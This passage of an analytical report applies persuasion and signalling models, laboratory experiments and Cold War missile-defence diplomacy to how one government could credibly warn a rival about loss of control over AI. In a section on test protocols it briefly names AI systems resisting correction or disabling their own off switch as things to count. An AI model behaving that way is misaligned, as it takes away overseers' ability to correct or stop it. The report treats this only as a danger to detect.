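The sender can make up for the rival's doubts by announcing a stricter test. If q is 0.90, a test that never misses real danger works as long as its false alarm rate is at most 17.7 percent. If q is 0.80, the limit is 7.4 percent. At either limit the rival slows down one time in three, because possible forged alarms replace the false alarms removed from the test. If q is below 0.74, the rival never slows down, even if the test is perfect.

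Lipnowski and colleagues call such a sudden drop a collapse of trust. They prove that whenever commitment benefits the sender, trust collapses at some prior and some level of credibility. This rarely happens right at full credibility, so an almost independent agency usually serves the sender nearly as well as a completely independent one. But q is the rival's opinion of the government's agency, and the government may not know how close that opinion is to the level at which trust collapses.

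A less trusted agency can be better for the receiver. In their main example, a head of state asks the central bank for a report that will encourage a firm to invest. The firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing, and would invest 1 without a report. With a fully independent bank, the leader commissions a vague report that raises average investment to 1.5 but leaves the firm no better off than it would be without one. If the bank is independent only two thirds of the time, the vague report no longer works, so the leader commissions one that reveals everything. Average investment is then 1.33, and the firm's expected profit rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the bank is any less independent, no report can persuade the firm to invest 2, so the leader does best to reveal nothing and the firm invests 1. A rival that could choose between several degrees of slowdown might benefit from lower trust in the same way,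 but a rival with only two options does not. In the running example, its payoff stays at 2.00 for every q.

Governments can also make tampering more damaging to themselves. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) describes a model by Nguyen and Tan in which a sender incurs a penalty that depends on both its message and the truth, which makes it more credible. If a forged alarm had a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, the harm to the sender from exposure would have to be more than ten times its gain from the slowdown to deter forgery. A free press and protected whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure, so the same promise may be more credible from a government that has them.

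### Alarms the rival can count but not check

A rival may be able to see how many alarms a sender raises without being able to verify any of them. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, compare this to a university that publishes its grade distribution, which can't secretly give everyone an A but could give the A's to the wrong students. They call a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't gain by reshuffling its messages without changing how often it sends each one.

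Suppose the sender assesses a hundred lines of AI research, and both sides expect ten of them to be dangerous. The sender promises to use its best test, which flags all ten dangerous lines and 23 harmless ones, and the rival slows down on every flagged line. The sender could secretly move ten flags from dangerous lines to harmless ones without changing the total of 33 that the rival sees.

Whether it wants to depends on what a slowdown is worth to it:

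- If a slowdown is worth 1 on any line, reshuffling gains it nothing. Lin and Liu prove that every disclosure policy is credible for a sender that doesn't care about the facts, so publishing the totals is as good as full commitment.
- If a slowdown is worth 1 on a harmless line, because of the lead, and 5 on a dangerous one, because it prevents an accident, reshuffling cuts the sender's total from 73 to 33. It keeps its promise.
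- If a slowdown is worth 3 on a harmless line and 1 on a dangerous one, reshuffling raises the total from 79 to 99. The rival expects this and ignores every flag.

Lin and Liu's used-car dealer is an example of the last case. The dealer wants to sell every car but would rather keep the good ones, so buyers can't believe any of the dealer's ratings.

This standard is easier to meet than the one for cheap talk, where a warning carried information only if the sender would lose from a needless slowdown. The sender that values slowdowns at 1 and 5 gains from every alarm, so its warnings carry no information as cheap talk, but fixing the number of alarms makes them believable.

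The method depends on having many separate cases. Lin and Liu show that their results hold approximately for a large finite number of cases, but whether advanced AI escapes control may be closer to a single question than to many separate ones. If all lines of research share a possible flaw, so that either all are dangerous or none are, the rival can't predict how many alarms an honest sender would raise. The method suits narrower claims better, such as which of many systems failed a test.

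### Paying to be believed

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, explains that a signal is costly when sending it directly changes the sender's payoff. His example is building weapons, which a less determined state might not want to pay for. A state that warns about AI could send a costly signal by slowing its own programme, publishing its own models' failures or giving up part of its lead.

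The rival in the earlier example thinks one sender in six has evidence justifying an estimate of 0.50, while the rest have evidence justifying 0.02. For a warning to be credible to this rival, it must carry a cost that a sender whose evidence justifies 0.50 will accept and one whose evidence justifies 0.02 will refuse, as with a costly test.

Slowing its own programme is a good way for a worried sender to distinguish itself from an unworried one. If the sender has the same stakes as the receiver, racing is worth 3 − 10p more to it than slowing down, where p is its estimate of the probability that the danger is real. A sender at 0.02 loses 2.8 by slowing down, while a sender at 0.50 gains 2, because it would want to slow down anyway. Suppose the rival's slowdown is again worth 1 to the sender if the danger is manageable and 5 if it is real. The unworried sender values that slowdown at 1.08,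 so it loses more than it hopes to gain if it cuts its own pace by about 39 percent. Slowing down also reduces the lead it wanted. And since the rival no longer expects to face a racing sender, it will slow down at a lower estimate of the risk, 0.30 instead of 0.50 in the first section's example.

Publishing failures works differently because the sender loses the same amount whatever it believes. The worried sender values the rival's slowdown at 3, so it would accept a loss of 2 to get it, and the unworried sender wouldn't. But this depends on the sender gaining more from a slowdown when the danger is real. If a slowdown were worth 3 when the danger was manageable and 1 when it was real, the unworried sender would value it at 2.96 and the worried one at only 2. The unworried sender would then accept any loss that the worried one would, so a large loss would show only how much the sender wanted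 the lead.

Giving up a lead removes the motive that the rival suspects. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, it also makes a lagging rival easier to persuade. With a capability gap of 0.2, the laggard joins a pause only if it puts the cost of catastrophe at 3.6 or more, and with no gap, 1.6 is enough. But giving up the lead leaves the sender more vulnerable if its rival breaks the pause. A sender that is ahead by 0.2 keeps pausing if the cost of catastrophe is above 1.4, while a sender with no lead does so only if the cost is above 8.9. A state that gives up its lead to prove its sincerity may therefore find it harder to keep pausing afterwards.

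The rival also has to see that the sacrifice is real. A government gives up little by slowing its AI companies when they are short of chips or electricity, or by imposing a pause that it can reverse next month. If it publishes the failures of a private company's models, the company loses customers, and the rival learns little about what the government itself would be willing to lose.

### When private diplomacy informs

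That paper by Trager is mainly about messages that cost nothing to send. In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality, and from then on Russia took German support for Austria into account, though Germany had staked no money and little reputation on the reply. Trager argues that Russia believed the reply because it might have driven Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy, and a Germany that cared little about Austria wouldn't have taken that risk.

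A warning about AI carries a similar risk, because it might convince the rival that the technology is worth racing for. Suppose the sender thinks the rival is equally likely to slow down or race harder, and that a harder race would leave the sender worse off by 2. Using the same values as before, a worried sender gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average by warning, while an unworried sender loses 0.46. The risk of provoking the rival therefore makes the warning more believable, because only a worried sender would gain by sending it.

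This can also keep a sender from giving a true warning. In some of Trager's equilibria, a determined state hides its determination because revealing it would prompt the other side to prepare for war, and the result is a war that an honest message would have prevented. A badly frightened government might likewise say nothing if it expected its rival to respond with sabotage.

*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) shows that having more than one issue in dispute also helps make a threat credible. In its model, one state threatens another that doesn't know which issues the first would fight over. If there is only one issue, nothing the threatening state says makes the other more likely to give way, because it would make the same threat whether or not it would fight. If there are two, it can show that it is serious about one demand by dropping the other.

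In his worked example, each issue has a 60 percent chance of being one the state would fight for. If the state says that only the first matters, the other side becomes certain that the state would fight for that issue and concedes it. If a state that cares about only one issue claimed that both matter, it would have a 64 percent chance of winning both, worth 50, and a 36 percent chance of war, worth 20, for an average of 39.2. Honesty gets it 45, so it admits that only one matters. The claim that both matter also raises the other side's estimate that the state would fight for both, from 36 to 69 percent.

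In 1961 Kennedy told Khrushchev that they were not then talking about Laos, which helped set Berlin apart as the issue on which he wouldn't yield. An American official could use the same logic with China by asking it to slow down research on AI systems that improve themselves, while accepting that it would go on building AI for factories and hospitals. An official whose only aim was to hold China back would be reluctant to make that concession. The parallel is loose, because the states in Trager's model reveal what they would fight for, not facts about the world. He also finds that signalling is less informative when the other side is likely to give way, since bluffing is then more rewarding. And if negotiators treat every concession as weakness, nobody makes one, so experience never corrects the belief.

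### Senders who want opposite things

The rival may also hear evidence from others, such as its own AI companies, which might want to keep racing and could commission their own tests. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders with exactly opposed interests who choose independent tests at the same time. They show that when there are only two possible states of the world, as in the running example, the receiver learns the truth in every equilibrium, unless the senders are indifferent to what it believes.

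Suppose the sender uses its best test, and the companies run one that proves the danger in one real case out of twenty and otherwise finds nothing. Since the companies' test sometimes catches real danger, finding nothing is slightly reassuring. It lowers the rival's estimate after the sender's alarm from 0.30 to 0.29, so the rival races, and slowdowns fall from 33 percent of the time to half a percent. The sender can recover almost all of the lost slowdowns by cutting its false alarm rate from 25.9 to 24.6 percent, but the companies can then reveal a little more. Each side can always gain by changing its test while the two tests together reveal only part of the truth. Only full disclosure is stable, and under it the rival slows down exactly when the danger is real.

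The result fails if the senders can choose from only a few tests, and competition can then leave the receiver knowing less. Ravindran and Cui find that a version of it still holds if each sender has a single test but can repeat it as often as it likes, as in a clinical trial whose sponsor picks the sample size. More generally, *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or reduce disclosure, depending on which signals each sender can use. Two governments that could test only their own systems might have too few tests to choose from for the result to hold.

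Separate governments may also know different things. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar's *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) considers senders who each see only one part of the truth. In the case of AI, two foreign governments might each press the receiver to restrict a different kind of research, with each knowing only whether the danger behind its own proposal is real. Each government commits to a test of the danger it warns about. The receiver will adopt at most one restriction, gaining if that danger is real and losing the same amount if it isn't.

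When both dangers are real, a sender who exaggerates is less convincing than an honest competitor, so it loses what would otherwise be a tie. If ties are common, that loss outweighs the gain from false alarms. Honesty is an equilibrium if, for each sender, the chance of a tie multiplied by how often the receiver picks that sender's proposal in a tie is at least the chance that only its own danger is real. If the receiver breaks ties evenly, the other danger must be real at least two thirds of the time when the sender's own is. Teja and colleagues' first example satisfies the condition, with a 49 percent chance that both dangers are real and a 15 percent chance for each alone. The condition fails if the two dangers are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being real. In that case, a sender that always claims its danger is real wins half the time, compared with three eighths if it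 is honest.

Competition between senders therefore works best when the dangers tend to be real together. That may be true of loss of control, since a method that fails to keep one advanced system in check could easily fail with others. Lin and Liu's method, which relies on a published count, needs the dangers to be unrelated.

The receiver can do without this condition by promising in advance how it will respond. Teja and colleagues prove that a suitable promise makes honesty an equilibrium whatever the prior. For example, the receiver can promise to adopt each proposal with a probability equal to the chance that its danger alone is real plus half the chance that both are. Since the response is then proportional to the evidence, a sender gains nothing on average by shifting the receiver's beliefs. If the senders respond with the truth, the receiver never has to act against its own interests,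 because under certainty it would want to do what the rule requires. It only has to convince the senders that it would follow the rule if they were vague.

### Neutral third parties

A messenger with no stake in the race may not be more credible. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that neutrality can make a mediator less believable. A mediator may need to warn one side that its opponent will fight unless it makes a concession. A mediator that only wants to prevent conflict has a reason to give this warning whether or not it is true, and the side that hears it knows this. That side is more likely to believe a mediator that favours it.

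An international body whose only purpose was to prevent AI accidents would have the same problem, because it would want both countries to slow down in every case. Beijing might give more weight to a warning from a country that sells equipment to Chinese AI companies, since that country would lose business from a needless slowdown. Political scientists still disagree about whether biased mediators do better in general.

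Kydd's argument is about what a mediator says. A third party that runs tests needs less trust, because if it follows a public protocol with staff from both sides present, the rival has to judge only whether the procedure was sound. In the earlier calculation, such a body helps if it raises q, and it helps most if it raises the rival's confidence above 0.74.

### Letting the rival run the test

The sender can also hand over the test and let the rival run it on the rival's own models. The sender can't alter the result or hide earlier runs, and it doesn't have to reveal its own systems. The main limit is that the rival's models may not be advanced enough to show the danger. Suppose the test never gives a false alarm but detects real danger only 30 percent of the time in the rival's weaker systems. A result showing no danger should lower the rival's estimate only from 0.10 to 0.07. If the rival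 mistakenly thinks the test always detects danger, its estimate drops to zero.

The rival must also think the test is worth running, so the sender has to offer a more accurate test than the one that would benefit the sender most. Even the 80/20 test raises the rival's average payoff by only 0.02, which hardly justifies running foreign software near its most valuable systems.

A rival in this position can bargain. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that a receiver can always ignore the sender. They expect the receiver to negotiate over how the sender produces evidence if it knows what the sender wants and the sender cannot commit first. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard one, maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In the running example, it gives a test with a false alarm rate of 7.4 percent. The rival slows down one time in six, and its payoff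 rises from 2.00 under the sender's best test to 2.50. A test that is always right would give it 2.70.

Easier checking can make the sender less open. In the model of *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), an audience can spend resources to check claims, and the sender's best public signal becomes less informative as checking gets easier. A government that expected its rival to run its own tests might publish less evidence, which would be a loss if that government's systems were the only ones advanced enough to show the danger.

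### Sharing the remedy along with the warning

Safety research can worry a rival because it often documents how AI systems fail, but it can also reassure the rival because it may contain a way to prevent the failure. Suppose the shared research includes a tool that removes a fraction m of the danger. Racing is then worth 3 − 10p(1 − m) to the rival, so the rival slows down only if the remaining risk, p(1 − m), is at least 0.30.

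Say that the sender's evidence justifies an estimate of 0.40 and the rival accepts it:

| What the sender shares | Rival's estimate of the danger | Risk the rival sees in racing | Rival's choice | Chance of an accident, if 0.40 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 10% | races | 40% |
| Evidence only | 0.40 | 40% | slows down | 0% |
| Evidence and a tool that removes half the danger | 0.40 | 20% | races | 20% |
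| Evidence and a tool that removes nine tenths | 0.40 | 4% | races | 4% |
| The tool that removes half, without evidence | 0.10 | 5% | races | 20% |

The evidence affects the rival's choice more than the tool does as long as the tool removes no more than a quarter of the danger. If it removes more, the rival goes back to racing. A mediocre tool can therefore leave both countries in more danger than evidence alone, because it reassures the rival without protecting it enough. A rival that is already cautious is easily reassured. If its estimate is 0.35, a tool that removes 15 percent of the danger restarts the race.

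Shared research may also speed up the rival's AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists this among the main risks of cooperation, along with leaks of sensitive information and opportunities to do harm, and argues that the risks depend heavily on the area of research. If the research raised the rival's gain from safe racing from 3 to 4, the rival's action threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.36.

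*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) both look to Cold War cooperation on nuclear safety as a precedent. RAND suggests that the United States may again want to keep its competitors safer in its own interest, but that it might be wiser to discuss risk management and incident reporting rather than technical matters. That would limit the help to Chinese capabilities, but it would also leave out the tools that might make Chinese systems safer.

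Evidence of a risk can be more credible when the sender also shares a tool for addressing it. A sender that only wanted its rival to fall behind would share the alarming results but withhold the tool, since the tool lets the rival keep racing. Sharing both is therefore a costly signal, because the sender gives up the slowdown that the results alone might have caused.

Whether to include the tool depends partly on how likely the rival is to believe the evidence. If the rival dismisses the evidence, it races with a 40 percent chance of an accident. The tool that removes half the danger lowers that to 20 percent if the rival uses it, whether or not the rival believes the warning. So a sender that mainly wants to avoid an accident should share the evidence alone only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to believe it. With the tool that removes nine tenths of the danger, that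 likelihood would have to be more than 90 percent.

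## Laboratory experiments on persuasion, disclosure and distrust

The calculations so far assume a receiver that applies Bayes' rule without error and a sender that knows how to exploit this. Economists have tested both assumptions by having people, mostly students, play the games for small sums of money. Psychologists have asked people on opposite sides of real conflicts to judge each other's proposals. The economists' experiments follow the models more closely, but the psychologists' experiments are more like the case of two governments that distrust each other.

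### Do people use the power to commit?

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University for *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. Each student played 25 paid rounds as either sender or receiver, with a new random partner every time. In each round a computer drew a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender was therefore like a state that wants its rival to slow down whether or not the danger is real. The receiver's prior for red was one third, and a receiver should guess red once their estimate reaches one half.

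The sender first publishes a rule for how often it will send a red, blue or blank message for each colour of ball. It then learns the colour and may secretly change the rule. The message comes from the published rule with 20, 80 or 100 percent probability, depending on the session, and otherwise from the secret revision. This probability works like q, the chance that a testing agency reports honestly. The formula that gave a minimum q of 0.74 in the running example gives 0.50 for the urn game, so a red message should persuade nobody at 20 percent commitment but can at 80 percent.

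In half the sessions, senders could send any message they liked. In the other half, they could leave the message blank but couldn't lie about the ball's colour. Fréchette and colleagues scored the senders by the correlation between the true colour and the guess a perfect reasoner would make after seeing the message. A score of 0 means the messages revealed nothing about the colour, and 1 means they always revealed it.

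| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeable messages, theory | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forgeable messages, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Unforgeable messages, theory | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Unforgeable messages, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

More commitment changed the students' behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, making them more informative when they could forge messages and less informative when they could only withhold information. They also broke their promises when they could. At 80 percent commitment with forgeable messages, their published rules alone scored 0.43 and their secret revisions scored 0.02. Partial commitment was worth almost as much as full commitment, which fits Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's result on almost independent agencies.

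With full commitment (the last column), the score was 0.77 with the ban on forgery and 0.34 without it. In theory the ban should make no difference here, because a committed sender can hide just as much by leaving messages blank. Fréchette and colleagues see the result as a new argument for making it hard to misreport. For two governments, it suggests that results the rival can check for forgery may convey more than a promise to follow a protocol, even one that is sure to be kept.

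Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap to a mistake they call commitment blindness, in which some senders behave under commitment as if they had none. At 80 percent commitment with forgeable messages, 30 percent of the observed strategies consisted of sending a red message whatever the colour, in both the published rule and the revision. The receiver learns nothing from such a rule, and the sender earns the least it can. With unforgeable messages, 33 percent of strategies fitted commitment blindness, but there the mistake led senders to reveal almost everything. The researchers can't tell whether these students misunderstood commitment, misjudged their receivers, or copied the move they planned to make later.

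A government might make the same mistake for a different reason. Officials who want to frighten a rival could be tempted to write a protocol that nearly always raises an alarm, and a rival that reads the protocol would ignore the alarm.

Other senders have learned to persuade, but slowly. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, gave senders at the University of Arizona two red cards and three blue ones to sort into red and blue envelopes. A computer picked one envelope, and the receiver, who could see how the sender had sorted the cards, guessed the colour of the card inside. If the sender puts both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes, a red envelope comes up 80 percent of the time, but it is equally likely to hold either colour, so the receiver is indifferent. If the sender puts in only one blue card, a red envelope comes up 60 percent of the time,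 but its card is twice as likely to be red as blue. The second arrangement pays the sender more unless indifferent receivers guess red at least three quarters of the time.

In the pilot sessions, with six strategies and 16 paid rounds at 80 cents a point, senders did no better than chance at choosing a strategy. Nguyen then cut the strategies to four, extended play to 80 paid rounds at 25 cents a point, and showed the 84 new participants how much each strategy had earned on average. The share of senders choosing the best strategy rose to about 70 percent by the end.

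This is encouraging for the theory but less so for its use between states. The students had exact probabilities and fast feedback, which a government warning its rival about loss of control would lack. The government's analysts could work out the best test on paper, which most undergraduates can't do in a few minutes, so it may do better at first than the students did. But the analysts wouldn't have 80 earlier rounds from which to learn how a rival responds to a test of advanced AI.

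### Do receivers update correctly?

Nguyen's receivers did what the theory predicted in 91 percent of rounds. Fréchette and colleagues' receivers did so less reliably. *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) examines 70 students who played a simpler version of the urn game, with full commitment and only red and blue messages. Receivers guessed red only 57 percent of the time when the evidence put the chance of a red ball above one half, and still guessed red 11 percent of the time when it put the chance below one half.

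They also reacted to the colour of the message, separately from what the message implied. When the evidence should have persuaded them to guess red, they did so 62 percent of the time if the message was red and 38 percent if it was blue. Some guessed blue even when the evidence for red was conclusive.

Suppose a rival behaved like these students, slowing down after 62 percent of alarms and 5 percent of silent results. The second figure is the share of students who guessed red after an unpersuasive blue message. The sender's best test in the running example would then bring a slowdown 24 percent of the time instead of 33. The figure would probably be lower still, because the students responded more to strong evidence than to weak, and the best test's alarms are as weak as a persuasive alarm can be.

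Most of the receivers were consistent, though. Almost nine in ten made at least four fifths of their guesses as if they had a fixed personal threshold above which they guessed red. Only a quarter of these thresholds were within five percentage points of a perfect reasoner's. The rest belonged to sceptics, who wanted more evidence than they needed, or to gullible receivers, who wanted less. A sender in the laboratory meets many receivers, so it can design its test for the average one, but a state faces a single rival and doesn't know which sort it is.

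That is another reason to make a test stronger than the one that is best in theory. From the receivers' actual responses, Fréchette and colleagues estimate that a sender would have done best with a score of 0.60 instead of the theoretical 0.50, which means sending a false red message for 37 percent of blue balls instead of half. The senders' tests were too weak, with a score of 0.34.

Senders gave better evidence when the receiver became visibly harder to persuade. In another treatment, with 72 students, a correct guess of red paid only 67 cents while a correct guess of blue still paid $2, which raised the threshold for guessing red from one half to three quarters. The gap between a perfect reasoner's average estimate when the ball was red and when it was blue rose from 0.30 to 0.42, but in theory it should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63. A sizeable minority of senders kept using tests that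 would have persuaded only the easier receiver. A state also faces a higher threshold when its rival expects it to keep racing, and it might well underestimate how much stricter its test needs to be.

Receivers may also object that the sender's best test gives them nothing, since people often turn down lopsided deals. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment by Au and Li (2018) that adds reciprocity, the wish to return good or bad treatment, to the standard model. Because senders chose the receiver's possible posteriors directly, nobody had to apply Bayes' rule. The results still departed from the standard theory, so faulty arithmetic is unlikely to explain all of the departures.

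Competition between senders helps receivers in the laboratory, though less than theory predicts. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared a single sender with two rival senders who reveal evidence publicly, one after the other. The single sender used a noisy test and the receiver followed its suggestions, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's model predicts. With two senders, receivers got more information and earned more, but the senders did not reveal everything. Ravindran and Cui's result that opposed senders end up disclosing the whole truth therefore seems to predict the direction of the effect but not its full extent.

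### Are people suspicious enough of silence?

In disclosure theory, a receiver should take silence as bad news for the sender's case. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (2021), using a game between one sender and one receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be less suspicious of silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback.

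Some trusting receivers are enough to stop the theory's chain of disclosures. In the earlier example, the sender's test result is graded from 1 (reassuring) to 5 (very alarming). Suppose half the officials who might read its file think silence means nothing in particular and so assume the average grade of 3, while the other half correctly work out which results the sender is hiding. If senders hide 1s and 2s, the trusting officials read silence as 3 and the suspicious ones read it as 1.5, which averages 2.25. A sender with a 2 therefore does better to hide it.

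In the running example, this mistake often changes nothing. A rival with an estimate of 0.10 races whether or not it infers anything from the sender's silence. But a rival at 0.35 has already slowed down. If it knows the sender ran one 80/20 test and published nothing, it should lower its estimate to 0.12 and go back to racing. If it overlooks the silence, it stays slow, which is what a competitive sender wants.

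People also fail to penalize silence outside the laboratory. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which disclosure fell short of what the theory predicts. Shoppers and diners have little time to ask what a label leaves out, but intelligence services employ people to ask such questions, so governments are probably more suspicious of silence than Jin and colleagues' receivers. Feedback is harder for governments to get. A receiver in the laboratory learns after each round what the sender was hiding, whereas a government might never learn which test results its rival withheld.

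Selecting evidence also seems to work. In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a player acting as a researcher could use private information to pick the sample that would make a result look good, and a player acting as an evaluator decided whether to approve it. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, while the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. A rival that discounted each warning according to how many tests it suspected had been run would have removed that gain.

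If inspection is limited, it may matter little who chooses what to inspect. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018), a sender made two claims, and the receiver could verify only one. In some sessions the receiver picked the claim to verify, and in others the sender did. Receivers saw the sender's best evidence more often when the sender picked, but they earned about the same either way. If two governments can't agree on which side chooses the systems for a joint test, the choice might have little effect on what the rival gains.

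Random checks also worked better than theory suggested in an experiment with 240 students at Utah State University. The experimenters varied the chance of a fact-check on the sender's message from zero to 75 percent. Senders didn't lie more to make up for the checks, although theory predicted they would, so the checks helped the receivers. This is some reason to doubt that easier checking makes senders less open, though a government might react more strategically than students, since it can plan for the checks it expects.

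### Does it matter who is speaking?

In most laboratory games without commitment, people trust each other too much. Fréchette and colleagues describe earlier cheap talk experiments in which senders revealed more of the truth than theory predicts and receivers believed them too readily. In their own sessions with forgeable messages and 20 percent commitment, every receiver who departed from the Bayesian benchmark was too gullible. These receivers knew that the sender gained if they guessed red, but they had no history with the sender, and nothing about the sender made them think of an enemy.

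Adversaries in a real conflict tend to err the other way. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers. When the interviewers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross and Stillinger called this tendency to rate a proposal lower when it comes from an adversary reactive devaluation.

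Reactive devaluation need not be a bias. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), following Ross (1995) in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, points out that someone unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably learn from who supports it, and that an enemy's support may be a bad sign. A pedestrian with a one-sentence summary of an arms treaty knows much less about it than Gorbachev did. On this reading, the 44 percent reflects the same sort of discounting that a Bayesian receiver applies to a self-interested sender. The survey can't show whether the pedestrians discounted by the right amount.

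Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, used real peace plans from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In the first of their three studies, Israeli Jews rated a plan written by their own government less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Even if discounting a rival's proposal is reasonable, it can mislead people. Participants in the first study who inferred that the plan favoured the Palestinians were relying on a false label, since their own government had written the terms.

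Some participants also distrusted their own side. Jewish hawks, like Arab participants, thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government of the time was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves didn't. If a rival's own scientists repeat a warning about AI, it might therefore convince the officials who already lean towards restraint and leave the rest suspicious of the scientists as well.

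The third study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who seems to have proposed them. If they do, spelling out the terms in more detail is not a complete remedy, since each side can reinterpret the details. Vague terms in a test protocol, such as "signs of resisting correction", could be reinterpreted in the same way. A count of how many times a system disabled its own off switch would be harder to reinterpret.

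None of these experiments varied the source of a warning about AI, and a warning differs from a peace plan. A peace plan divides gains between two sides, so an enemy's authorship is direct evidence about who benefits, whereas the source of a factual warning matters only because an enemy might have said the same thing if it were false. But a warning about loss of control usually comes with a request to slow down, which is a proposal like a peace plan, and a receiver that dislikes the request may doubt the danger as a result. The participants were also ordinary citizens whose answers had no consequences. Officials have better information, which should make them discount an enemy's message less if the discount comes from ignorance, but looking easily fooled hurts their careers.

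The rival's reply can affect opinion in the sender's own country. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had offered the Palestinians. Their rating of the concession depended on whether the report said that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. If a government offers to slow its own AI programme to make its warning credible, the rival's answer may change how much support the offer has at home.

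## Cold War attempts to convince a rival of a shared danger

During the Cold War, American officials and scientists tried to persuade the Soviet Union that missile defences would feed the arms race. Scientists in both countries later warned that a nuclear war could chill much of the planet. The United States also told the Soviet Union how it guarded its weapons against unauthorised use. The records show fairly well what one side told the other, but less well why the other changed course when it did.

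### Missile defence

By the early 1960s a group of American scientists and officials believed that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, would leave both superpowers worse off. They argued that a country feels safe from attack as long as it can strike back afterwards. If its rival builds a defence that might stop the retaliation, the country adds missiles until it is confident that they would get through, and the rival responds in kind, so both end up with more weapons and no more protection.

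Soviet physicists could check much of this argument for themselves, because it rested on how cheaply an attacker could overwhelm or fool a defence.

The Americans used several channels. In January 1964 William Foster, who ran the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch that he thought both countries could forgo a major ABM system, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. PIR Center (2021), a Russian research institute, quotes this account from Dobrynin's memoirs. In *Arms Control Physics*, the Princeton physicist von Hippel recounts that American scientists proposed a treaty to Soviet colleagues in unofficial talks the same year.

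The Soviet Union had already begun building a missile defence system around Moscow, and its officials held that defence was moral and offence immoral. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, later admitted that his side had not thought the 1964 proposal worth analysing. He explained that Soviet memories of the Second World War were too vivid for anyone to propose a ban on defences alone.

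By 1967 the argument had reached the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) summarises what he told British prime minister Harold Wilson in London that February. Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences spurred the other to build new offensive weapons. He objected to what he took to be the American reasoning, that offensive weapons were the better buy, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also asked whether the British were trying to save the Americans money, and concluded that they were simply supporting Washington, so he did not treat them as a neutral third party.

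Four months later Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the case to him over lunch. A National Security Archive (2021) photograph caption describes the premier as "bemused". According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than defences did, and complained that McNamara took a "commercial approach". Johnson answered that he wanted to discuss both kinds of weapon. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he added that he had held back full ABM development to leave time for talks. Kosygin still thought the proposal covered only defences, and saw little prospect of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued.

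Kosygin seems to have understood the argument but distrusted the people making it. He had himself described the link between offence and defence in London. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) instead attributes the rejection to bafflement, arguing that the Soviet military controlled nuclear doctrine, so the party's leaders had probably never heard the link explained in detail.

He had reason for distrust, because the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles and bombers. A ban on defences alone would have preserved that lead while requiring the Soviet Union to give up a system it had already started, so an American government that cared only about its lead would have made the same proposal.

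An American diplomat wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk from Moscow that August, in a letter the National Security Archive has published, that he had assured Dobrynin the United States was not "trying to freeze an advantage". Dobrynin thought the setting at Glassboro had weakened McNamara's case. He said McNamara had spoken in front of too many people and had been much more convincing when the two of them talked alone. He also hinted at a long debate inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that no diplomat could answer.

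In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build its own limited ABM system, which he said was meant to defend against a Chinese attack. Johnson thereby gave up whatever credit he had earned at Glassboro by holding off on deployment.

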